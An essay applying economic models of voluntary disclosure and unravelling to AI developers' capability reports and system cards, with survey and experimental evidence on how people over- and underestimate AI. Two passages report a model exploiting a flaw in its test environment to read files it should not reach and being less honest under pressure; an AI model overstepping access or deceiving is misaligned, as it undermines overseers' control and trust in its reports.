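# Whether overestimation of AI capabilities makes developers disclose more about them

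## Capability reports and why silence can count as bad news

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) decide much of what the public learns about how capable their models are. They run most of the tests, choose which results to publish, and write the product descriptions. Buyers, regulators, investors and competitors then act on what they have read and on what they assume about the rest. Many people may think a model is more capable than it is, and a developer who knows this has to decide whether to correct them. Economists have studied similar problems since the early 1980s, mostly using oranges, diamonds and used cars as examples. Their research offers some help in working out whether overestimation makes developers publish more or less about their models.

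### What developers publish, and for whom

A capability report is anything a developer publishes or submits about what a model can do. The fullest kind is the system card, a long document released with a new model that describes how the developer tested it and what the tests found. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one language model with different safeguards, is more than two hundred pages long. Its chapter on capabilities gives benchmark scores (results on standard sets of test problems) in software engineering, mathematics, computer use, legal work, healthcare and the life sciences. Other chapters cover cybersecurity, resistance to misuse, the model's conduct when it works on its own, and its welfare.

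The card includes judgements as well as scores. Anthropic concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. Some of the findings are unflattering. Anthropic reported that the model is less honest under pressure than its recent predecessors, and that an outside tester saw it exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it should not have been able to reach. OpenAI also issues system cards. Before releasing its model Astra, it promised to include further details of its safety, security and alignment testing in the card at launch.

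Launch pages serve buyers, who mostly want to know whether the model will do their work. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices, speeds and achievements, including a formalized proof of Fermat's Last Theorem finished in 30 hours. Investors look for a guide to future revenue. There is direct evidence that rivals also read the cards, since Anthropic took most of its figures for competitors' models from the competitors' own publications or from public leaderboards. Anyone unwilling to read a two-hundred-page card can turn to a reviewer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, worked through the newest Anthropic card on his blog and concentrated on what had changed.

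Regulators read for danger, so the same sentence can be bad news to one reader and good news to another. Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, a model from one of its less capable lines, that the model "does not advance our capability frontier". A buyer who needs the best model available will take that as a reason to look elsewhere, while a regulator worried about dangerous capabilities will find it reassuring.

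It is hard to tell how much of this disclosure is voluntary. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recorded promises that several leading developers had made to the US government to report their systems' capabilities and limitations, when governments were only beginning to write reporting duties into law. They proposed sharing commercially sensitive details about training only with governments, and information about risks and safeguards with governments, independent experts and other participating developers. Two years later, some reporting has legal backing. Anthropic keeps a compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU AI Act's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and engages outside evaluators under it. Other parts of the card rest on the company's own Responsible Scaling Policy, which commits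 it to testing for catastrophic risks and publishing the findings. The feats on a launch page seem entirely voluntary. Anthropic also leaves out a lot. *Behold Mythos!*, a news article about the earlier Fable 5 and Mythos 5, lists their parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed.

### Unravelling

If a developer publishes nothing about a model, readers who think about the developer's motives will assume the model is worse than average. This leads to what economists call unravelling, in which every seller but the worst discloses because buyers read silence as bad news.

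Take four developers whose models have quality 100, 75, 50 and 25. Buyers know that these four levels exist but cannot tell which developer has which. They pay whatever quality they expect. Each developer knows its own quality and can prove it for free. If all four stay silent, buyers expect the average, 62.5, and pay that. The developer at 100 is losing 37.5, so it publishes. Buyers now know that nobody still silent has a 100, and silence is worth the average of 75, 50 and 25, which is 50. That is too little for the developer at 75, who publishes too. Silence drops to 37.5, the average of the last two, and the developer at 50 publishes. Only the developer at 25 remains, and buyers know it. It gets 25 whether it publishes or not. (The developer at 75 would have gained by publishing at the outset, since 75 beats 62.5. The order makes no difference to where the process ends.)

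This can all happen at once, because buyers can work through the whole chain of reasoning before any developer discloses anything. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrated this with boxes of apples. A buyer can see that a box holds at most 100 apples and knows that the seller has counted them. The buyer should assume an unlabelled box is empty, since a seller with three apples would have written "at least three" on it. By the same reasoning, a label saying "at least six" means exactly six. Buyers can work this out without past dealings with the seller, as long as they have an idea of what the seller would gain by disclosing. The argument holds even for a monopolist, which mattered to Grossman because buyers know least about new products, and a new product often has only one seller.

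Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for what he called a persuasion game. An interested party, such as a salesman or a regulated firm, chooses which facts to show a decision-maker, such as a buyer or a regulator. The decision-maker responds with "extreme skepticism", assuming any missing fact is very unfavourable, so the interested party does best by revealing everything relevant.

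Milgrom's proof assumes that buyers' beliefs are right on average, and overestimation violates that assumption. A seller can always reveal everything, so no seller settles for less than full disclosure would bring. This means that no product looks worse than it is. Buyers also understand the sellers' strategies, so their beliefs match the truth when averaged over all the sellers they might face. If no product looks worse than it is and beliefs are right on average, no product can look better than it is either. When buyers overestimate on average, this last step fails, and some sellers can collect more than their products are worth as long as they keep quiet.

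### What unravelling needs

The full result holds only if disclosure is free and verifiable, buyers know that the seller has the information, and readers distrust silence. Each of these conditions is hard to meet in the case of AI.

The simplest problem with the argument is the cost of disclosure. Grossman limited it to facts that can be communicated and checked at low cost, and gave the example of a doctor who could not explain his ulcer research to a patient without putting the patient through four years of medical school. For an AI developer, the disclosure cost includes testing, writing the report and giving information to rivals. *Communicating quality*, by Daughety and Reinganum, reviews earlier models in which disclosure has a cost, so only the better sellers disclose. In the market of four developers, a disclosure cost of 15 stops the process halfway. The developer at 50 would keep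 35 if it disclosed and 37.5 if it stayed silent, so it stays silent, as does the developer at 25. Silence is still bad news, but buyers can't tell which of the two silent developers is worse.

Daughety and Reinganum add that a seller who publishes no report may still reveal its quality through its price. In their model, better products cost more to make, and a good seller can signal its quality by charging more than it otherwise would. Price seems a poor substitute for a report in AI, at least between versions of a model. Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens (the units in which developers bill for text), according to *Behold Mythos!*, while Anthropic priced its upgraded successor, Fable 5.2, at $8.

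Verifiable disclosure is information that a seller can withhold but not falsify, such as the weight of a diamond. Grossman observed that a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world does not qualify, because nobody has said what "best" means. In Grossman's account, a seller who cannot prove quality directly can instead offer a warranty against something anyone can observe later, such as a breakdown. A score on a public benchmark that outsiders can rerun is fairly close to verifiable. Much of a system card is harder to verify, since Anthropic ran most of its evaluations (tests of what a model can do or how it behaves) in-house. Outsiders did check some claims. Researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reached findings consistent with Anthropic's view of how far the model could automate AI research.

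Selective reporting can also mislead, even when every statement is true. In Milgrom's model, a buyer can take in only some of the facts, say ten out of a hundred. The salesman shows the ten most favourable, so a sensible buyer assumes that the other ninety are no better than the worst of those ten. Readers of a launch page are in roughly the same position, and should probably assume that the missing benchmarks are no more favourable than the worst one shown.

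The requirement that buyers know the seller to be informed is harder to meet in AI than with apples. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) pointed out that developers do not know what their systems can do until they test them, and sometimes not even then. Test results depend on elicitation, the effort evaluators put into drawing out a model's best performance, and weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. So a developer who publishes nothing about some ability may have tested for it and disliked the result, or may never have tested for it, and an outsider often cannot tell which. That gives the developer at 25 an excuse that the seller of apples lacks. Milgrom's result assumes, in effect, that buyers can check the statement "I have reported everything I know", and he left the case where they cannot for later work.

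A sophisticated buyer understands why a seller might stay silent, but many real buyers may not. Ispano and Schwardmann (2021), in *Cursed Consumers and the Effectiveness of Consumer Protection Policies*, consider this a likely key reason why complete unravelling is so rare in practice. They cite a study by Mathios in which producers of sufficiently fatty salad dressings left the fat content off the label, although printing it would have cost almost nothing. High costs cannot explain the omission, but it makes sense if shoppers failed to infer that unlabelled dressings were high in fat.

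### The disclosure rule and three kinds of error

All of these cases fit one rule. A developer discloses when

V(q) − c > V(s)

A developer with true capability q publishes a report when V(q) − c > V(s), where V is its payoff when readers believe its capability to be at a given level, c is the cost of disclosure, and s is the capability readers infer from silence. If the readers are buyers, V rises with capability. If the reader is a regulator who adds restrictions as capability grows, V falls, and the least capable developer has the most to gain from publishing.

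Readers' mistakes about undisclosed capability enter the rule through s. A verifiable report shows everyone q, and even the naive buyers in Ispano and Schwardmann's model believe disclosed quality. So the effect of a mistake on disclosure depends on whether it raises or lowers V(s), the payoff from silence. People use "overestimation" for at least three different mistakes, and there is no reason to expect them all to move V(s) in the same direction.

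An upward bias is a shared tendency to believe that undisclosed capability is higher than it is. Readers can have this bias even if they completely distrust silence. Buyers facing the four developers might correctly infer that only the least capable one would stay quiet, yet overestimate its capability at 45 when the true figure is 25.

A naive buyer, by contrast, may know the field's average quality but draws no conclusion from a missing report, and so assumes that a silent developer is average. Economists call such buyers "cursed". For them s stays at 62.5 whatever the developers do, so the developers at 50 and 25 keep quiet even when disclosure is free, and the naive buyer overpays by 12.5 or 37.5. Ispano and Schwardmann note that when average quality rises, naive buyers become more wrong about a low-quality seller who stays silent. If the best developer improved from 100 to 140, the average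 would rise to 72.5, and so would the naive estimate of a silent developer whose model had not changed. This could matter a good deal in AI, where the leading models improve every few months.

Random estimation errors differ between buyers and average to zero. For example, one buyer might rate a silent developer's capabilities at 5 and another at 45, when the truth is 25. A survey of all buyers would find no overestimation on average, but a survey of customers might well find some, because the people who guessed high are the most likely to buy. Milgrom described the same effect in auctions, where bidders whose estimates are right on average still find that they have overestimated the things they win, unless they lower their bids to allow for it. Whether these errors make silence profitable probably depends on which buyers the developer needs. A developer with a few licences to sell can rely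 on the people who guessed high, but one that wants nearly the whole market also has to persuade those who guessed low.

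## What users get wrong about AI capabilities

So far overestimation has only been an assumption. Whether people overestimate AI depends a good deal on what they are judging. Someone can trust a chatbot's answers too much, misjudge how much time it saves, and still have little idea how good the best models have become.

### Whether an answer is right

People are fairly bad at noticing when a language model is wrong. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with 301 people in the United States. Each participant read 40 questions, each with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o answered trivia. The researchers also recorded each model's internal confidence (the probability it assigned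 to its own answer), which participants could not see.

If a judge is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers they rate 70% likely to be right are right. For all three models, participants' ratings were further from the true accuracy than the model's internal confidence was. Steyvers and colleagues call this the calibration gap, and on the multiple-choice questions most of the participants' error was overconfidence. Participants also struggled to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Given one of each, they rated the correct answer higher about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal confidence was higher for the correct answer 75% to 78% of the time.

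In the second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how much doubt they expressed. Long explanations made people more confident than short ones, and short ones made them more confident than a bare "I am sure that the answer is A". The extra length did not help people spot errors. Expressions of doubt lowered people's confidence. When the researchers kept only the cases where the stated doubt matched the model's internal confidence, people's ratings became more accurate. A developer can therefore change what users believe about a model by changing how it writes, without publishing a capability report.

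The overconfidence may partly reflect the choice of questions. The researchers chose questions across the whole range of model confidence, including many at the low end, and the models answered only 50% to 63% of them correctly. A participant who expected a chatbot's usual success rate would have looked overconfident on that set.

In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 people 20 logical reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test to solve with help from ChatGPT running GPT-4o. Beforehand, participants guessed that ChatGPT alone would get 16.5 right, but it averaged 13.65 over 100 runs. After solving the problems with it, they raised their guess to 17.7. A few people seem to have entered numbers above 20, because answers in some subgroups vary more than a 20-point scale allows, but the subgroups without that problem guessed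 17.7 and 18.0. Participants clearly overestimated ChatGPT, and using it made them overestimate it more. This bias may not have lasted, because a current model would probably get nearly all 20 right, which would make a guess of 16.5 too low.

General surveys are less helpful here because they rarely compare what people believe with how the models perform. Enock (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, found that 63% to 70% of respondents trusted the accuracy of model answers at least somewhat, depending on the subject (health, law, elections, climate change or public services). *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) reports a US survey of 1,503 people in which 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. About three quarters of those who answered a question about checking said they check its output at least some of the time. All of these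 answers could be reasonable given how the models perform.

Some people also trust AI too little. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) describes a lie-detection experiment in which participants who thought they were better than the model strayed further from its scores. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) reviews similar work, including a study of 249 people in which those who overrated their own competence tended to ignore AI advice they should have taken.

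### How much AI helps

The main result of the law-test study is that participants overestimated their own scores. With ChatGPT's help, they answered 13 of the 20 problems correctly but thought they had answered about 17. Fernandes and colleagues found the same pattern in a second study of 452 people, even though they paid participants for judging themselves accurately.

Only part of that gap is an error about ChatGPT. Participants thought they would have scored 11.6 without it, implying a gain of 4.9 points from using it. A separate group of 3,543 people averaged 9.45 on the same problems without AI, which puts the real gain at about 3.5. If the two groups are comparable, participants overestimated ChatGPT's help by 1.4 points, and the other 2.1 or so points of the gap came from overestimating what they could do unaided.

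Software developers have made a larger mistake about AI's benefits. In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks, some with AI tools and some without. According to Angels Den's *The 3x is a feeling*, the developers expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards still believed it had made them 20% faster. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

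That result is now out of date, and METR has had trouble replacing it. In February, METR (2026) reported on a second experiment with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR thinks the true gain is probably larger, because the developers who relied on AI most did not want to work without it. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks so they would not have to do them without AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. So developers overestimated the benefit in early 2025, but it is unclear whether they still do.

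There is no better trial, only self-reports, which tend to be high. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. The median estimates for the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR also examined seven people who had claimed gains of ten times or more on at least two measures. It could see public work from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

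Even specialists with good access find it hard to measure how much AI helps. A METR team spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team found that progress on well-defined tasks was roughly twice as fast as before, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis. METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. METR acknowledges in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of this.

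All of these studies measure misjudged benefit, which is different from misjudged model capability. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the two can differ. Its three studies had 2,691 participants in total and used short tasks, such as adding two numbers or naming an Olympic medalist. People expected AI to save them 55.7 seconds per task on average, but it saved 7.5. On the easier tasks, it made them 10 seconds slower. They predicted their unaided times quite accurately, but tasks with AI took twice as long as they expected, mostly because of time spent writing the prompt and reading the reply. Their mistake would have been much the same even if the model had answered every question perfectly. Experience did not help here either. People who had just used AI chose it for 44.5% of later tasks, against 27.7% for those who had worked alone, and were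 more inclined to believe it was faster.

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) tracked 718 firms as they adopted AI coding tools. They found that programmers became more productive, but that the gains did not fully carry through to the software the firms produced. With AI agents, which work through tasks with little supervision, code review became the bottleneck because reviews took longer and more of the code needed revision. A manager who bought the tools based only on the coding gains would expect too much from them, even if the developer had reported their capabilities accurately.

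### How good the best models are

Forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, though only slightly. Todd's own forecasts for the two benchmarks below were higher than most but still far too low.

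| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task, in human working time, that models complete 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
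| Share of work tasks done with AI assistance | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In December 2024, the median estimate from more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would first solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous list of open questions in mathematics, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, on the Navier-Stokes equations, in September 2026. By 2025, experts had come to expect such a solution a little sooner. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the median expert gave a 60% chance of AI solving one, or substantially helping to, by 2040. Todd had put the chance of this happening by December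 2027 at 7%.

Forecasters showed the same bias in an earlier tournament. Models scored much higher than expected on three benchmarks covering mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that subject experts had given these results probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%, while superforecasters had given them 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%.

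Forecasts over a single year have been better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for 2025 was about right on two benchmarks and fairly close on two more. Its only large miss was on a cybersecurity test, where it was 20 percentage points too low. At least one well-known forecast predicted progress that was too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own scenario of very rapid progress and found that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%.

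Investors' beliefs are harder to check. Revenue forecasts are only a rough substitute, because revenue also depends on prices and sales, and someone could be right about a model's abilities but wrong about its revenue. These forecasts have also tended to be too low. Even Lifland and Kokotajlo's scenario put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion. Todd, who predicted $225 billion for the leading developers combined by the end of the year, may turn out to be an exception.

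A 2025 forecast differs somewhat from a belief about a model on sale today, but most people do not follow AI closely, and anyone who last looked a year ago is in effect relying on an old forecast. If they assume a new model is like the last one they tried, they will probably underestimate its best abilities. They may still be right about its effects on the world. Todd and most other forecasters expected little change in GDP or employment by now, and so far they have been right.

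### Why the errors point in different directions

People trust chatbots' answers too much but expect too little of the best models. A plausible explanation is that they judge AI much as they would judge a person. Somebody who gives a long and fluent explanation usually knows the subject, and somebody who slips up on easy questions is unlikely to prove a famous theorem. Neither inference works well for language models, so judging AI this way would lead people to overestimate how reliable its answers are and underestimate the hardest things it can do. People also overestimate how useful AI is in everyday work, but that is probably more because they forget the time they spend on prompts and checking.

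*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expected an AI's different abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they were not. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted what GPT-4o would choose when acting for a person, and their average predictions were much closer to what people chose than to what the model chose. For *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan collected 19,000 examples of people seeing a model get one question right or wrong and then guessing how it would do on another. The guesses followed consistent patterns. When the stakes were high, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse on the questions people chose to give them, because people's expectations did not match the models' strengths.

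Individuals vary widely around these averages. In the law-test study, participants' guesses about their own scores had a standard deviation of 3.7 points, roughly as large as the average overestimate. The lowest-scoring group overestimated by 4.5 points and the highest-scoring group by 1.7. Participants with more technical knowledge of AI overestimated slightly more. Experts also disagree widely. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. In a related survey, Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median forecasts for the hard version of LiveCodeBench Pro were low, but a quarter of superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by 2030.

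The gap between the public and AI developers is even wider. For *The AI expectations gap* (2026), Sacher, Cotter and colleagues surveyed US adults and staff at Anthropic, where they did the research. 39% of the adults and 91% of the staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26% said that it cut a suitable task to a quarter of the time or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic staff. Some of that difference in time saved may be real, since people who build AI probably have better tools and more practice with them. Two buyers can therefore give different estimates and both be right about their own work. Even where the average buyer expects too much, a fair number will expect too little.

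## One developer facing buyers who expect too much

The easiest case to analyse has many developers, each the only seller in its own market, and buyers who all make the same mistake. The developers' models range evenly in capability from 0 to 100, and buyers pay a price equal to the capability they believe a model has. A developer can prove its model's capability by publishing a report, at a cost of c. If it publishes nothing, buyers work out which developers would stay silent and estimate the model's capability as that group's average plus b points, where b is the amount by which they overestimate AI.

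### The disclosure threshold

The better a model is, the more its developer gains from proof, so there is a threshold, t, below which developers stay silent. The silent group runs from 0 to t and averages t/2, which means that buyers pay t/2 + b for a silent developer's model. A developer exactly at the threshold earns the same either way:

t − c = t/2 + b

Solving for t gives

t = 2(b + c)

With a disclosure cost of 5 and no bias, t is 10 and 90% of developers publish. The rest have models too weak to justify the cost. A bias of 20 raises t to 50, so only half publish. A bias of 45 raises t to 100, and none publish.

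The bias raises the threshold for disclosure by twice its own size because it draws better developers into the silent group. In the unbiased market, the silent developers range from 0 to 10 and average 5. If buyers start adding 20 points, a silent developer receives 25, and every developer below 30 prefers that to paying 5 for a report. The silent group now averages 15, so its members receive 35 and developers up to 40 join. The threshold then rises to 45 and eventually settles at 50. This is unravelling in reverse, since each developer that goes silent makes silence slightly more attractive to the next.

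A silent developer then collects 45, so one with a model worth 10 is overpaid by 35. A few silent developers are underpaid. One with a model worth 48 would like buyers to know its value, but proving it costs 5 and would leave the developer with 43.

Underestimation, by contrast, leads more developers to publish. Suppose publishing a report lowers a developer's payoff by 30, perhaps because rivals would learn something useful from it. With unbiased buyers, the threshold is 60, so 40% of developers publish. If buyers underrate silent developers by 10 points, the threshold falls to 40 and 60% publish. A developer at 50, for instance, gets 20 from publishing in either case, but its payoff from staying silent falls from 30 to 10.

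When a report costs 30, underestimation can raise disclosure to 70% at most, because no developer will spend 30 to prove a capability worth less than that. When a report costs only 5, the limit is 95%, barely above the 90% of developers who publish anyway. Overestimation can have a much larger effect when reports are cheap, since it can reduce disclosure from 90% to zero.

These results assume that a report eliminates buyers' bias, which may be too optimistic, as the gap between coding gains and finished software suggests. If buyers overrate published capability by d points, the threshold becomes 2(b + c − d). If they overrate published and unpublished capability equally, the biases cancel and disclosure is the same as in the unbiased market. If they overrate published capability more than unpublished capability, overestimation makes developers publish more.

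The result also depends on whether buyers add a fixed number of points or exaggerate in proportion. Buyers who overrate the silent group by half would pay 1.5 times its average, and if a report cost 5, the threshold for disclosure would be 20. If reports were free, the threshold would be zero, because 1.5 times zero is zero, and unravelling would be complete. A fixed bias of 20 points would keep 40% of developers silent even with free reports, because buyers would pay 20 for a model that could do nothing.

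### Naive buyers

The buyers above reason correctly about who stays silent and then overrate the whole group. A naive buyer skips the reasoning and assumes that a silent developer is average, which in this market means 50. Suppose a share x of buyers are naive, the rest are sophisticated and unbiased, and the developer negotiates a price with each buyer separately. Silence then earns 50x + (1 − x)t/2 per buyer on average. Setting this equal to t − c gives

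t = 2(50x + c)/(1 + x)

A developer that must charge everyone the same price can instead stay silent, charge 50, and sell only to the naive buyers, which earns 50x per buyer in the market. If 50x is more than c, the threshold is 50x + c. The table compares the two cases for a disclosure cost of 5.

| Share of buyers who are naive | Developers who publish, with separate prices | Developers who publish, with one price |
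|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 90% |
| 20% | 75% | 85% |
| 50% | 60% | 70% |
| 100% | 45% | 45% |

Ispano and Schwardmann analysed a single-price market in which a product is either good or worthless. The seller of a good product discloses its quality, charges its full value and sells to everyone. The seller of a worthless one says nothing, charges the price of an average product and sells only to naive buyers. With a single seller, any policy that makes buyers less naive helps them at the seller's expense.

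Even when every buyer is naive, 45% of developers still publish. Naive buyers never pay more than 50 for a model whose developer stays silent, so a developer whose model is well above average always gains by publishing. When buyers share an upward bias, the price they will pay has no such limit, because they raise their estimate of the silent group as better developers join it. Naive buyers therefore let developers of below-average models stay silent, while a large enough shared bias could persuade even the leading developers to stop publishing.

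### Flaws that buyers have not imagined

Even a naive buyer knows that models differ in capability, but some flaws never occur to buyers. For example, a company installing an AI agent may not have considered that the agent could read files it wasn't meant to access, as an outside tester saw one of Anthropic's models do.

Li, Peitz and Zhao (2014), in *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness*, modelled a monopolist whose product contains a possibly harmful ingredient. Aware buyers know about the ingredient but not how harmful it is, while unaware buyers assume the product is fine. Disclosure costs the firm nothing to produce, but information meant for aware buyers also alerts some unaware buyers.

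In one of their examples, 40% of buyers are aware and disclosure would alert another 20%. If the harm is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, the firm discloses only when it is below 50. At exactly 50, the firm is indifferent. If it stays silent, the aware 40% assume a harm of 75, the average of everything from 50 to 100, which takes 30 points off the average buyer's valuation. If it discloses, 60% of buyers take off 50 points each, which also comes to 30. (This holds when the product is valuable enough for the firm to want both kinds of buyer.)

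By the same reasoning, if disclosure alerted every remaining buyer, the firm would disclose only harms below 25. If 60% of buyers were aware from the start and disclosure still alerted another 20%, it would disclose harms up to 60. If the firm could inform aware buyers without anyone else noticing, it would disclose everything. Li and colleagues therefore reach the odd conclusion that a firm better able to keep unaware buyers unaware will disclose more.

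Their model also implies that buyers tend to stay ignorant of a problem, because a firm has little reason to discuss it when few buyers know about it. News from outside the firm can change this. Li and colleagues give the example of the 2008 Chinese milk scandal. After press coverage taught the public about melamine, an industrial chemical that had been found in milk powder, producers began advertising that their powder contained none.

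They also found that a firm never gains by warning buyers that the ingredient may be harmful without saying how harmful. Among firms issuing such a warning, the one with the least harmful product would do better to say how harmful it is. A regulator might still want to require the warning, which could even be better for buyers than full disclosure, because a firm that expects to reveal everything may decide not to launch the product.

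This may partly explain why system cards are franker than launch pages. Most people who read a two-hundred-page system card probably know what can go wrong with a language model, so an unflattering finding there alerts few buyers who weren't already aware of the risks. The same finding on a launch page would reach many people who had never thought to worry about it.

### When the developer has only an opinion

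The sellers discussed so far knew exactly what they were selling. An AI developer that has not tested a model for some ability has only an opinion about whether the model has it. Before paying for the test, the developer has to guess how the result would change buyers' minds.

Kartik, Lee and Suen (2021), in *Information Validates the Prior*, proved a general result that applies to this situation. Suppose Anne and Bob start with different estimates of something and both revise them correctly when evidence arrives. Under fairly standard conditions, Anne expects evidence to bring Bob's estimate closer to her starting estimate, and expects more informative evidence to bring it closer still. Bob likewise expects evidence to bring Anne's estimate closer to his starting estimate.

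For example, a developer might believe that its model's capability is 60 while buyers believe it is 40. Both will give a test result the same weight as their original opinion. The developer expects the test to show 60, which would move buyers up to 50. If buyers start at 80 instead, the developer expects the same result to bring them down to 70, so it would be paying for a test that it expects to lower its price. A more accurate test would make this worse, because buyers would give it more weight and end up closer to 60.

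So a seller is keener to inform pessimists than optimists. This comes from its wish to be thought well of, and disagreement alone would not produce it. Che and Kartik (2009), in *Opinions as Incentives*, separated the two by modelling an adviser who can look for evidence before a decision-maker acts. If both of them will see whatever turns up, the adviser's gain from finding evidence is

R + (2ρ − ρ²)μ² + 2ρwμ

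R is the benefit of being less uncertain, and ρ is the weight given to the evidence, between 0 and 1. μ is how much higher the adviser's estimate is than the decision-maker's, and it is negative if the decision-maker is more optimistic. w is how far above the truth the adviser wants the decision to be.

An adviser who only wants the right decision has a w of zero, so the last term is zero. The middle term depends on the square of μ, so this adviser is equally keen to correct overestimates and underestimates of the same size. An adviser with something to sell has a positive w. Suppose ρ is 0.5 and w is 20. If the adviser thinks the decision-maker's estimate is 20 points too low, the last two terms are 300 and 400, and both give the adviser more reason to search for evidence. If the adviser thinks the estimate is 20 points too high, the terms are 300 and −400, so the adviser would rather not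 search unless R is large.

When only the adviser sees the evidence, however, the decision-maker cannot tell an adviser who found nothing from one who is hiding something, and so is sceptical of any adviser who presents no evidence. This gives the adviser another reason to look for some. Che and Kartik found that when an adviser and a decision-maker want the same thing, the more they disagree, the harder the adviser works to find evidence and the more of it the adviser holds back. They concluded that a decision-maker should still choose an adviser who disagrees at least slightly, because the extra effort is worth more than the lost candour.

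In these models, the developer's own opinion of its AI matters as much as the truth. A developer that shares its buyers' overestimate expects a test to go well, so it has no reason to avoid one. This could be fairly common, given how much more Anthropic's staff expected of AI than the general public did. Such a developer will probably run plenty of tests and face the harder choice only when a result disappoints. The developer most likely to skip a test is one that already suspects its buyers are too optimistic.

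### How people respond to silence

All of this theory assumes that sellers predict how buyers will interpret silence and act on that prediction. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested that assumption in a laboratory game. A sender had private information and chose whether to share it with a receiver, who then had to act. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not suspicious enough when a sender withheld something.

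The researchers also asked players about their beliefs. How much senders withheld was strongly related to what they expected receivers to do, and those expectations were accurate on average. This is good evidence for the mechanism behind the threshold formula, in which sellers withhold information because they expect buyers to respond well to silence. It is not quite proof, because the senders formed these beliefs themselves, and someone who wants to withhold information may be inclined to believe that the receiver won't mind.

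Laboratory games can rule out some innocent explanations for silence, such as a high disclosure cost. Ispano and Schwardmann read the evidence as showing that people in such games tend to be either naive or sophisticated, with fewer in between. This fits a market in which a share x of buyers is naive better than one in which every buyer is slightly biased. They also point out that these games lack prices and competing senders, either of which might make receivers more suspicious.

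Jin and colleagues found this lack of suspicion when people did not get repeated feedback, so experience may reduce it. AI buyers get plenty of experience, because new models arrive every few months, but the feedback is often poor. A customer who finds that a model is bad at contract law may never learn whether the developer tested for that and left out the result.

Shoppers had a similar problem with salad dressing. Producers could choose whether to print nutrition labels until the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act required them on most food sold in the United States. In *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, Mathios (2000) compared the market before and after the change, using label information and supermarket scanner data. Before the change, every low-fat dressing had a label and most of the fattier ones did not. This is roughly what the naive-buyer model predicts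 when disclosure is almost free: producers of better-than-average products disclose, and many of the others don't, so buyers assume their products are average.

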